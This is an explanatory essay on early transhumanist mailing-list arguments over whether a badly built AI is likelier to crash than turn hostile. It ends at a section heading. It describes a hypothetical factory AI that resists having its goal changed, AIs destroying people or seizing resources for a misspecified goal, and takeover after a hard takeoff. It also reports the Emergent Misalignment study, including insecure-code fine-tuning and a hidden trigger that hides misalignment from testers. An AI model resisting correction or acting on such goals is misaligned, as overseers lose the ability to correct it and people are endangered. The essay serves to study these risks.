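# Is a failed AI project more likely than a hostile one? The argument and its bearing on accident risk

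## What the question asks

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, people on transhumanist mailing lists argued for versions of the claim that a badly built artificial intelligence (AI) is more likely to fail to work than to attack its makers. They reasoned that a system must be able to single out people as opponents, make plans against them and carry the plans out before it can attack them, and that a programming mistake normally makes a program crash rather than giving it these abilities.

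Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind. From 1991 many of them talked on an email forum called the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky as very active there around the turn of the century. In 2000 Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, and founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that aimed to design a safe advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

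The claim may imply that carelessness in building AI wastes money but does little other harm. Whether it implies this depends on an outcome the claim leaves out and on what "more probably" means.

### Three outcomes instead of two

There are three outcomes to distinguish. An AI system may not work, it may be hostile, or it may work very well and, without being hostile, do something its makers never wanted.

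*Non-working failure* means that a project ends with a system too weak or too broken to affect the world much. An everyday example is an app that crashes every time someone opens it.

*Wrong-goal failure* means that a system works well but pursues something its makers did not intend. For example, a navigation app that minimises travel time might send evening traffic down a narrow street past a school. The app works as programmed, but its programmers also cared about quiet streets and children's safety, which they left out of its goal.

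A *hostile AI* is a system whose aims include harming or defeating people. The nearest thing in ordinary software is ransomware, whose whole purpose is to do damage, for example by locking a hospital's files until the hospital pays.

Old stories about badly worded wishes illustrate the difference between hostility and a wrong goal well enough. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Singularity Institute's book-length account of how to build a safe AI, sorts these stories into two kinds. In the diabolic kind, a resentful djinn picks the most harmful reading of the order, so a man who asks for renewed youth becomes an infant. In the golemic kind, an artificial creature obeys literally because it understands no better, and polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. Yudkowsky thought people brought up such scenarios far more often than their severity and probability warranted.

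The golem is a slightly misleading model, because a system with the wrong goal need not misunderstand anything. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the same theory, describes an AI in a car factory whose makers have given it the absolute goal of painting cars green. The management then decides it wants red cars instead. The AI can predict that with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green, which is bad by its present goal, so it resists the change. It has no grudge against the management and may understand perfectly well what the management wants.

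To people in the factory, this would look a lot like a machine turning on its makers. By the definitions above, it is still a wrong-goal failure, because the car painter opposes people only as a by-product of its goal. The original claim doesn't cover this case, because its reasoning is about mechanisms that would make an AI hostile, which the car painter lacks.

In the texts of 2001, an "unFriendly" AI may be hostile or may simply have the wrong goal, so readers have to check which is meant each time. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, regardless of what goes on inside it. *What is Friendly AI?* uses "hostile" and "unFriendly" as synonyms for the villains of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. But *Creating Friendly AI* also counts as unFriendly an AI that kills everyone without being hostile. Asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous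 open problem in mathematics, it turns the solar system into computing hardware for the task, and everyone dies in the process.

### Capability and goals

The three outcomes depend on two properties that can vary separately. *Capability* is how much a system can get done, including how wide a range of tasks it can handle and how much difficulty it can overcome. A *goal* is the state of the world the system works towards.

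Having a goal need not involve wishes or feelings. Yudkowsky's standard example is a thermostat that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers the room towards 73. Under his more general, technical definition, a device shows goal-oriented behaviour when it acts differently from different starting points, so that its surroundings end up in a narrower range of states than they started in. On a hot enough day, the room will rise above 75 despite the air conditioning. The thermostat still has its goal, since it keeps the room cooler than it would otherwise have been, but it lacks the capability to achieve it.

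A mind can also engage in what Yudkowsky calls goal-oriented *cognition*. It represents how the world is and how it should be, predicts what each available action would lead to, and picks the action that would make the world as it should be. The car painter's resistance depends on that kind of prediction, which a thermostat can't make.

Non-working failure is a lack of capability, whatever the AI's goal. The other two outcomes both require a lot of capability. In the car painter example, the same defect in the same goal can lead to either non-working failure or hostility, depending on how capable the AI is. *What is Friendly AI?* notes that an infantlike AI that tried to stop its programmers from changing it would be unlikely to succeed. The programmers would fix the goal, perhaps without noticing that the AI had resisted.

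One case doesn't fit this distinction well. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity: Just Say No!*, a post to the Extropians list, allowed that an insane AI might be "randomly destructive", which suggests a system strong enough to do damage but too disordered to have a steady aim. How likely such a system is depends on whether an AI can become powerful without coherent goals. Two years later he doubted that it could, at least if it rewrites itself. He wrote that if such an AI chose its actions by alphabetical order, they would cancel each other out, and the mind would either tear itself apart or seize up in a string of error messages.

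*Alignment* is the current term for the goal side of the problem, which is getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This overlaps with making the system capable but is a different job. As *What is Friendly AI?* points out, any AI able to do serious harm must already be good at learning facts and correcting false beliefs. Whether it will also correct its goals when its makers spot a mistake in them depends on whether they designed it to treat its goals as open to correction. Alignment also differs somewhat from Friendliness. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the benevolent thing even if a programmer was wrong about what that was, whereas a system aligned with its user does what the user intends, and the user may intend harm.

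### Accident and misuse

In discussions of AI risk, an *accident* is harm that no person intended, and *misuse* is harm that somebody intended and used an AI to cause. The crashing app and the navigation app are both examples of accidents. Ransomware is an example of misuse. It is hostile because a criminal wrote it that way, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who wants to treat hostile AI as a kind of malfunction.

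Some people think all the danger comes from AIs made hostile on purpose. A blog post on the economics site Econlib (2016) objected to Yudkowsky's argument that AIs will not be nice automatically. The author replied that nobody is automatically nice, and that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously "un-nice" only because many governments will make them so on purpose. He or she found this no more frightening than the governments themselves.

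That objection does not refute the original claim, because a weapon that does what a government ordered is not a badly built AI. The claim is about botched projects, so a hostile outcome has to mean hostility that nobody built in deliberately. Any count should keep the two kinds separate, because a system that a ministry wanted to be hostile is no evidence about how often carelessness produces hostile ones.

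### Seed AI and hard takeoff

With ordinary software, the difference between a program that doesn't work and one that pursues the wrong goal is seldom urgent, because the makers can watch what happens and correct it. The people on the lists were often discussing a kind of project whose makers might not be able to do this.

A *seed AI* is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly, with each version using its abilities to build a better one. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents Yudkowsky's definition alongside earlier related ideas, including the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was a modest precursor. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb written as code, some of which rewrote others. Yudkowsky said it was, in a sense, the first attempt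 at a seed AI. Many of the rewritten rules caused errors, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running.

A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours or weeks. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" as other names for a hard takeoff, and says that one might leave people only one chance to get safety right. Yudkowsky had set a stricter standard in 2001. He wanted the first version of any project that might take off to contain no *nonrecoverable errors*, meaning mistakes that nobody can correct once the system is running. The clearest example is an error that disables the system's own means of correcting errors.

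He also said he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely course of events, as well as the prudent one to plan for. A reader who doubts that can still follow the rest of the argument. A soft takeoff changes how many wrong goals people catch in time, and so how many end in failures that can be patched.

### What "more likely" can mean

Yudkowsky complained in *Creating Friendly AI* that people who picture AIs as adversaries expect human-style failures instead of those that are "actually most probable or worrisome". The most probable failure may not be the most worrisome one, so the claim that a failed AI project is more likely than a hostile one can be true without settling which failure is more worrisome. That claim has at least three readings.

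The question can be read *per project*, as being about how a typical attempt to build an advanced AI will end if the builders do it badly. Every abandoned prototype then counts as much as the one system that changes the world. Even a rare outcome may occur once over many projects, but that is a separate calculation. Everyday experience of crashing programs is most obviously relevant to the per-project reading.

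On the *given power* reading, the question covers only systems that turn out strong enough to matter. This excludes by definition any system too weak or too broken to affect the world, so that kind of failure has probability zero and the comparison in the original claim no longer applies. The remaining comparison is between how often powerful systems have a wrong goal, how often they are hostile and how often they do what their makers wanted. Experience with crashing programs does not obviously help estimate any of these.

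The question can also be about *expected harm*, which weights the probability of each outcome by the damage it would do. The three readings can have different answers. In an invented example, 1,000 badly run projects produce 990 duds that do 1 unit of damage each, nine powerful systems with the wrong goal that do 1,000 units each, and one powerful hostile system that does 20,000. A dud is the most likely result per project (99%), and a wrong goal is the most likely among the ten powerful systems (90%), but the hostile system carries the most expected harm (20,000 units, against 9,000 for the wrong goals and 990 for the duds). If the hostile system did only 5,000 units of damage, wrong-goal failures would carry the most. The original claim is true in both versions, because duds outnumber hostile systems by 990 to 1.

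Yudkowsky made a calculation of this kind himself. He argued that an AI running a traffic system could affect the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI far beyond human ability could affect billions, so a 0.1% chance of the second should count as much as the certainty of the first. He added that he was not a strict utilitarian about such calculations and wanted only the qualitative lesson that people should consider stakes as well as probabilities when deciding what to prepare for. His caution was warranted, because he also held that the harm from a failure of Friendliness could be arbitrarily large, and multiplying by an arbitrarily large number settles the answer whatever the probabilities are.

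People who read the question differently may agree on all the facts. Yudkowsky compared this to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers will pay as forecast, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will come, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, *What is Friendly AI?* observes that the conservative assumption for an AI researcher is that the first generally intelligent AIs will be "comically stupid", while for a safety researcher it is that they may be clever enough to harm people. The article adds that safety researchers need not worry about an "utterly bankrupt" project, which will probably be too simple to hold even the basic features of Friendliness.

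Billy Brown expressed both attitudes in one sentence on the Extropians list. He wanted people to make sure their seed AIs were sane "in case one of them actually works" (quoted in Molloy, 1999, *Re: Singularity: Just Say No!*).

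## How the argument was made on the early mailing lists

Brown evidently expected most seed AIs not to work, but he said so only in passing. The claim that a botched AI is more likely to fail than to attack seems to have no single original statement. Several people posted parts of it while mainly arguing about something else, often whether anyone should build a superhuman AI at all.

### Sane and insane AIs

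*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. In a January 1999 Extropians thread called "Singularity: Just Say No!", Brown wrote that a sudden Singularity was unlikely, but that nobody could control whether it happened. In his view, it depended on facts of nature, such as how hard it is to raise intelligence. If those facts were unfavourable, the first AI to pass some threshold would quickly become superintelligent, which is why he gave his advice about sanity.

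J. R. Molloy disagreed, writing on 26 January that a sane seed AI was a greater threat than an insane one because human cultures are themselves insane and a sane mind would be completely at odds with them. Yudkowsky answered the same day that if human culture was really that bad, he would side with the AIs. He also thought people had got a few things right, which a sane AI would share, whereas an insane AI would have nothing in common with anyone and might be randomly destructive. Molloy replied the next day that he had considered this, and feared random destruction less than organised human violence.

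Molloy's reply resembles part of the original claim, since he thought disordered force was less frightening than force with an organisation behind it. But he and Yudkowsky were both picturing an insane AI that ran well enough to do damage. They were discussing how bad it would be, whereas Brown's "in case one of them actually works" is about how often one would run at all.

### AI against nanotechnological war

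Two months later, in a thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", list members compared AI with another danger, nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that one person could use to destroy the world, and he put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. His most realistic date for a seed AI becoming superhuman was 2020, and he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. On his earliest dates, the war could come in 2003 and his own AI project could succeed in 2006. War would come before AI on both schedules, so he thought people could not be choosy about the kind of Singularity they got.

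Den Otter posted these figures on 25 March 1999 to dispute them, arguing that Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. In his view, nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and the real threat came from "Powers", the list's word for superhuman minds, because no human could predict what one would do. He proposed moving to Mars to work on uploading, which means transferring a human mind to a computer, and thought everyone else's Singularity should wait until he could become a Power himself.

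Yudkowsky raised two separate worries in his replies that day. One was that an early transhuman mind, whether it began as a human or an AI, might run amuck. The other, in a different post, was how fully developed Powers would treat humans, which he called a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He still wanted to take that chance because he thought a good outcome this way was about ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined.

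On these assumptions, a seed AI that never worked would have left people to face the nanotechnological war without help. Yudkowsky said in January 2000 that without Powers such a war would wipe everyone out, so he could have agreed that most AI projects would fail and still have regarded failure as a disaster. The claim that a failed project is more likely than a hostile one is comforting only if the world is fairly safe without AI, so that failure does little more than waste some money.

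Brown (1998) did not accept the premise about nanotechnology, writing in December that even a fairly specialised assembler, a machine that builds things from molecules, would have more components than a space shuttle and would be enormously hard for people to design. This is the same "it probably won't work" argument, applied to the rival technology.

The numbers in these exchanges were guesses. In January 2000, den Otter proposed a 50% chance of extinction by AI because there was no hard evidence either way, then said he believed the chance was much higher but preferred a less controversial figure for discussion. In March he asked where Yudkowsky had got a 30% chance of surviving the AI route. According to den Otter's reply, Yudkowsky said he had pulled it out of thin air.

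### Who expected a flawed AI to fail

Rob Harris dismissed the idea of a hostile AI more bluntly than anyone else in these threads. In November 1999 he wrote that a builder has to tell a system what to do, not what to avoid, because no system does everything until somebody restrains it. He called talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis "crap". His view is close to part of the original claim, that an AI will not attack anyone unless somebody has given it the means.

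Yudkowsky agreed with Harris about building systems, and was not worried about a nemesis either. But he thought Harris had misunderstood the purpose of a seed AI, which was to keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or could create nanotechnology. If that worked, a list of what the programmers had put in would soon be a poor guide to what the system could do.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had come close to saying that a damaged mind stops working. Brown (1998) had called seed AI extremely dangerous and proposed a safer tool that would have one goal and stop running once it achieved that goal. The tool would have no module for thinking about thought, and it could rewrite other programs but not itself while it ran. Yudkowsky (1998) objected that the missing abilities were too central to useful intelligence to leave out. Without self-watching and self-improvement, he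 wrote, Eurisko would "collapse in a heap". He also quoted a science-fiction novel in which someone tries to break the will of an artificial mind. The mind has no will, only a way of functioning, so breaking that would ruin the machine rather than make it obedient.

Yudkowsky was describing only the deliberate removal of parts. He was less certain about mistakes in general. He doubted that self-awareness would emerge spontaneously but "wouldn't bet the world on it", and he was more worried that programmers might code it without realising. He also considered accidental patterns. If one of an AI's rules of thumb happened to deliver its results on processor ticks divisible by 17, the AI might learn to trust whatever arrived on those ticks. He thought such effects would stay minor because he could not see how they would build up.

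In February 1999 Yudkowsky described how an AI project could fail without a crash, because its makers kept shutting the AI down. He was arguing with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, about whether builders could give an AI lasting values. Yudkowsky said that arbitrary values would not survive until the AI was superhuman: "The AIs will keep changing on you and you'll keep shutting them down." This kind of failure requires the makers to notice the change, and in the same post he doubted that they could understand a half-developed seed AI. He compared them to a blind man trying to understand a painting pixel by pixel.

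The most explicit prediction of an AI that does nothing came from den Otter, who was among the most worried people on the list. On 18 March 2000 he wrote that a mind with no self and no bias in its motivation would "probably just sit there and do nothing". He expected the same of any system without goals, but he expected a mind with even a harmless goal to become selfish.

On SL4, Justin Corwin predicted something more like stalling. In a 2004 essay on the economics of AI, he expected early designs to be faulty and poorly suited to increasing their own intelligence. He thought a design was as likely to stop improving at the level of a mouse or a dolphin as at a level too far above people to measure. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length in his reply of 29 December and said he used to think that way too.

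### Who expected it to turn on people

On 9 December 1998, Brown (1998) told the list that programmers cannot write even a simple, static program without bugs, and that a seed AI would consist of at least several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code. Bugs make a crash seem likely, but Brown expected them to lead to a revolt. He concluded that any fixed "morality module" would eventually break or the AI would get round it, while a module that could change would mutate unpredictably. He also thought a clever enough AI would realise that its makers were trying to control its mind, and he called this "a recipe for disaster".

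The existence of bugs does not establish whether a failed AI is more likely than a hostile one. Brown imagined bugs in one part of the program while the rest kept getting smarter, whereas someone who expects a crash imagines a bug that stops the whole program. His step from a broken module to an angry AI is weaker, because it assumes that the AI would object to control as a person would.

In a March 2000 post, den Otter argued that a superintelligence could revolt without any bug. He reasoned that it must survive to do anything, and that to survive it needs control over its surroundings, which other intelligent beings reduce. It would therefore study them, rank them as threats or benefits, and act accordingly. Yudkowsky answered that selfishness comes from natural selection, which AIs would not have gone through. Den Otter thought this missed the point, since a mind needs to survive whether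 or not its aims are altruistic.

Yudkowsky had granted part of this a few days earlier, on 13 March. He agreed that survival might be a subgoal of nearly everything, and argued that an AI whose goal was to protect humanity could not sensibly destroy people as a threat to that goal. But he allowed that destroying them as a threat to the goal of manufacturing shoes "might be a 'valid' chain of logic". The shoemaking AI is a wrong-goal failure, like the car painter, so his defence worked only if the builders got the goal right.

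Den Otter also suggested that a simple glitch might turn a protective AI against people. Yudkowsky accepted full responsibility for making an unbiased engineering estimate of the probability, but he did not give one there. He had considered a "programmer override" and decided that the social anxiety it caused would do more harm than leaving it out. He argued that intelligence opposes Murphy's Law and that a self-improving AI should learn to rise above its programmers' errors. Den Otter answered, "Yes, *if* you can get the basics right."

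### How positions moved

In December 1998 Bostrom argued that intelligence does not guarantee goodness. A very intelligent being might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it, so he thought builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this proposal exactly the wrong answer. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers, including moral ones, and he expected any values chosen by its builders to go wrong. For instance, an AI told to value human survival, and given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He wrote that errors in the first design would "either cancel out or amplify".

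The following February he went further and claimed that he could write an AI with no initial goals. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals. A cold military commander can do without emotions, but he still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. If Bostrom was right, any AI capable enough to matter would have goals, and somebody would need to get them right.

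In the same exchange, Bostrom said that ordinary precautions such as confinement and close monitoring should be adequate for AIs of roughly human intelligence, and that danger would arise only with "seriously superhuman malicious intellects". Brown assured him that posthumans would not wake up one morning and decide to be psychotic. Bostrom was not wholly reassured, because he thought competition might produce selfish AIs, indifferent to human welfare, that would wipe people out and take their resources. Yudkowsky said nobody would be dumb enough to build an AI that wanted to compete with its own children.

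The Singularity Institute launched *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. It provided the background to a shorter set of guidelines for AI developers, and its list of frequently asked questions came from years of mailing-list arguments. Yudkowsky had stopped relying on a mind without initial goals to find the right answers by itself, and now described design features that would produce a benevolent AI. Much of the book argues against expecting humanlike retaliation, selfishness or rebellion, but it also discusses ways Friendliness could fail without malice, under headings such as "Non-malicious Mistake".

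*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven "bangs", Bostrom's word for sudden disasters that would wipe out intelligent life. This is compatible with the claim that most badly programmed AIs fail. A superintelligence already works, by definition, so Bostrom was comparing it with other catastrophes, not with failed AI projects. The wording is still a change from "malicious intellects", since bad programming need not involve malice.

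Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the book on different grounds. He proposed training AIs to value human happiness instead, with smiles as one sign of it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that the Institute had set no rigorous standards for words such as "good" and "mistaken", so wealthy organisations could define them to suit themselves. He also thought its model of intelligence put too much weight on reasoning from evidence and too little on learning.

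Hibbard's main complaint was political. He quoted a passage in which the Institute argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also most likely to handle Friendliness well. This is a version of the original claim, because it implies that builders too unskilled to get the goals right will mostly be too unskilled to build anything powerful. Hibbard answered that corporations and governments would choose the goals, not the researchers, because they would own the five-billion-dollar computers on which the most powerful AIs ran. He expected corporations to want profit and governments to want political and military power. He wanted a public movement to force them to build AIs that protected everyone's interests, and a government agency to monitor the work.

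Hibbard's point holds even if skill at AI and skill at Friendliness are perfectly correlated. A highly skilled team can carry out a harmful instruction well, and nothing has gone wrong from the owners' point of view. Part of his worry is therefore about misuse, but an owner who asks only for profit may also cause harm that nobody intended.

He posted the critique to SL4 and another list, and a long argument followed. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested that much of the disagreement came from different views about how fast the Singularity would develop. In June 2006, Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing, this time about whether a problem Yudkowsky had raised applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general or only to some algorithms.

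By then Yudkowsky no longer believed that building an AI and making it safe were linked. In his reply to Corwin he said that making a Friendly AI was harder than hacking together "a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", though that was not easy either. A team might therefore be skilled enough to build a self-improving AI but not to make it Friendly. He missed the days when he thought he could throw "cool-seeming algorithms" at the problem. Asked what AI was likely to do, he said it would turn the solar system into paperclips.

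He also admitted in passing that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, and defending that view had left him prone to making a mistake about AIs.

The old posts were less confident than this makes them sound. In March 2000 he and den Otter agreed that AI motives were a coinflip, and that the AIs might be nice or might wipe everyone out. He believed that a mind above some level of intelligence could see which moral decisions were objectively correct, if any were, but he did not promise that those decisions would favour humans. He later gave up the hope that a mind would correct its own values simply by getting smarter. Without that hope, there is one less reason to expect that a botched AI, powerful but with bad initial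 goals, would end up with good ones.

In the 2004 post, Yudkowsky also asked Corwin to imagine a coin that may be biased to land heads 90% of the time. Someone who thinks the coin is probably biased should count their remaining doubt once, not at every toss. If the chance of the bias is 80%, the chance that the coin is biased *and* lands heads three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 58%. Applying the 80% again at each toss gives (0.8 × 0.9)³, or about 37%, which is too low. Similarly, the likelihood that an AI project will fail is a reason to give less weight to the case where it succeeds, but not to be more relaxed about each further step within that case.

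### What the participants took for granted

Most of these people pictured an AI that programmers would write by hand. Brown, for example, estimated its length in lines of code, and Dan Fabulich pointed out in March 2000 that Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a really good debugger. Hibbard, who wanted AIs to learn their values by reinforcement, was an exception.

The original claim depends heavily on this picture, or something like it. A program written by hand can stop at one wrong instruction, so it is natural to expect mistakes to cause crashes. But if a system learns its behaviour, the mistake may be in what its makers reward, and the program then runs without error and learns the wrong thing.

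Yudkowsky added an assumption that works against the claim. In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay on how a self-improving AI would develop, he said that an AI able to perceive code directly would find debugging incredibly easy. Such an AI would presumably remove bugs that slowed it down, but it would have no similar reason to correct a mistake in its goals, since by those goals there would be nothing to fix. Once the AI worked well enough to repair itself, self-repair would therefore reduce crashes but do little about wrong goals.

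The plans also tended to centre on one leading project. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of completing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky wanted the result to be a single "Sysop", a superintelligence that would keep all the others from harming anyone. Den Otter thought that if people insisted on building one, they should build between three and ten and have them vote, like the computers on a space shuttle. Corwin accepted that many projects might get results at about the same time, although he believed his own was in a privileged position.

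The claim that a typical botched project will produce a dud rather than a dangerous AI can hold for any number of projects, but it is reassuring only if there is just one. Suppose a botched project has a 99% chance of producing a dud. With one such project, a dangerous AI is very unlikely. With a hundred such projects, all independent, the chance that at least one produces something other than a dud is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

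Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, while Brown thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely. In August 1999 Yudkowsky imagined open-source seed AI code, a worldwide computing network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, and said it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". He also told den Otter that if a Sysop had not turned against people in the first few hours, it never would. Den Otter replied that a few hours might be millions of years of thinking for such a mind, and that a longer life gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

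The claim does not depend on a hard takeoff, because a botched AI can crash whether progress is fast or slow. The speed of progress mainly affects what people can learn from the crashes. They may see a series of weak and faulty AIs before a strong one if the takeoff is slow, but in a hard takeoff the last failed AI and the first one too powerful to stop might be consecutive versions of the same program, separated by a single bug fix.

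## Why hostility was not expected to arise by itself, and when it can

Yudkowsky told den Otter briefly that selfishness comes from natural selection. He explained this at length in chapter 4 of *Creating Friendly AI*, the fullest early argument that a badly built AI would not become hostile by accident.

### The argument from evolved complexity

Humans were the only intelligent beings around while human instincts evolved. Yudkowsky argued that people therefore assume, usually without noticing, that anything that thinks has a human psychology. In his example, a human who is punched in the nose will hit back or has to make an effort not to. An AI would have to understand a surprising amount before it hit back.

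If a human punched the simplest kind of AI, it would register that a fist had hit it and decide to stand somewhere else next time. A more experienced AI might work out that the human had aimed, so the fist would follow it. It might then ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should occasionally punch itself. Hitting the human is not an obvious next step, since on the face of it this only damages somebody else. To see any use in it, the AI needs the idea of an opponent, which it might get from games like chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other. It also has to recognise that it and the attacker are opponents, and that people attack less when they expect retaliation. Even then, it might conclude that hitting back is a mistake, because a crowd that has just watched a machine punch a human will want to destroy the machine.

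Another of his examples was an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory to do it well. Somebody who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that it now predicts congestion less accurately, but it can't tell from the missing memory that the person was attacking *it* rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic.

Humans are born with an instinct for retaliation, including the adrenaline and a sense of how hard it is acceptable to hit back. Such an instinct is a *complex functional adaptation*, meaning a set of parts that work only in combination and that natural selection put together over a very long time. Yudkowsky wrote that these do not appear in source code by themselves. Suppose a working instinct for retaliation needed only twenty separate details, and a random mistake had an even chance of getting each one right. All twenty would come out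 right about once in a million attempts. A real instinct presumably needs many more details, each much less likely to come out right by chance.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness. Natural selection favours individuals who look after themselves and their relatives, so human goals centre on the self. An AI without that history would start with no self-interest, so it would not have to give any up as a saint does. Yudkowsky called a self-centred goal system "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away".

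Self-serving beliefs have a less obvious evolutionary origin. He imagined four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. One admits he wants the perks, another says she would do about as well as anyone, a third sincerely overrates himself, and the fourth lies about how good she would be. The third gathers the most support, because he makes the best promises and nobody can catch him lying. Over many generations, this favours people who sincerely think too well of themselves. An AI without such ancestors would be no more likely to bend its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of any other creature.

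The last trait on his list was rebellion. Humans inherited resentment at low status and the urge to overthrow the chief from ancestors for whom tribal politics largely decided who got food and the best mates. His FAQ includes whether AIs will decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's. His answer begins, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?"

If this is right, people who fear a revolt will guard against what *What is Friendly AI?* calls "the wrong malfunctions". They will add restraints to an AI that has no wish to escape, and spend less effort on whether its goals are good. The article compares this to charging at full speed at a door that is already ajar. It also warns against the opposite error of assuming that an AI will have the nicer human traits without anyone building them in.

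Kindness is a complex adaptation too, so the reasoning that predicts an AI without hatred also predicts an AI without concern for anyone, which makes the prediction much less reassuring. In a footnote, Yudkowsky supposed that his traffic controller cared only about traffic. It might start running over pedestrians to speed things up, because it had never considered that this was bad.

### Exceptions Yudkowsky allowed

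Yudkowsky thought an AI might retaliate whenever doing so served its goals, and would stop when it no longer did. People often told him that such an AI would turn this tactic into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He replied that a computer would save perhaps 1% of its reaction time this way, but would then also retaliate when doing so worked against its goals. This is a good answer about instincts but, as with the shoemaking AI, people are safe only if the builders got the goals right.

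He also admitted that some random faults might be more likely than others. A fault inside a mind is more likely to attach value to something else inside that mind than to a tadpole, so errors that make an AI value part of itself could be relatively common. He still expected these errors to be no more likely to "carry through" than errors that make an AI value tadpoles, but he said little about why.

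His other exception was an AI bred by artificial evolution. He thought it would develop self-serving beliefs only if its makers recreated the conditions that produced them in humans, including competition, lying, and something like a face that gives liars away. He said nobody could do this by accident, but he could not rule out that somebody would be silly enough to do it on purpose.

The argument covers two sources of humanlike hostility, evolution and deliberate design, but includes much less about copying. A parrot can repeat an insult without having evolved the anger behind it, and a system that learns from people might copy much more of their hostility than insults.

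Yudkowsky briefly considered whether an AI could get the idea of punching back from human writing. In one footnote, he expected a seed AI to have read archives of the internet, including thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back. In another, he allowed that a fairly stupid AI could quickly retrieve the idea from its memories of human literature. But he did not expect such a crude AI to be consistently hostile. He thought it might just as well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it.

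### Hostility learned from text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are uncomfortably similar to the AI in that footnote. Developers begin with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes feuds, war propaganda, revenge tragedies and science fiction about murderous robots. To predict what a vengeful character will say next, the model has to represent something about vengeance. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers like a helpful assistant.

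Nobody needs to program hostility into such a model, because its training text already contains it. The twenty details in the pizza calculation no longer have to come out right by chance, since people got them right when they wrote the text. It is still uncertain how large a mistake it takes to bring the hostility out.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, reported that fairly narrow training can be enough to produce hostility. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes their discovery as an accident. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The researchers then asked the models about things other than programming, such as how to make money quickly.

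On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In 2001, Yudkowsky guaranteed that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about how humans had become obsolete, but language models can produce such speeches.

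Two control experiments help narrow down the cause. In one, the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code written for the same requests, and the models stayed aligned, so practice at coding was not the cause. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models showed no broad misalignment either. The assistant's code was identical in the original and modified training sets, but only the original set suggested that the assistant was betraying the user.

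The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Those models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about it would have found nothing wrong.

Schneier (2025), in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, a post on his security blog, quoted the study's summary and called the properties of these models "so, so weird". One of his readers disagreed, arguing that the model was trained on more or less everything, including text that associates insecure code with hackers, criminals and AIs that enslave humanity. In the reader's view, it is no surprise that a model trained to do one criminal thing does others.

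The evidence that a model like this is a hostile AI, with a steady aim of harming people, is weak. It consists mostly of answers to questions, and Betley and colleagues stressed that all their models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that might strangle someone or might burst into tears fits them fairly well. But the original claim was that hostility requires machinery nobody has put there, and these researchers added bad code, not hostile speech or a plan against anyone. A careless company could easily do the same by accident.

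### Why a narrow lesson spreads

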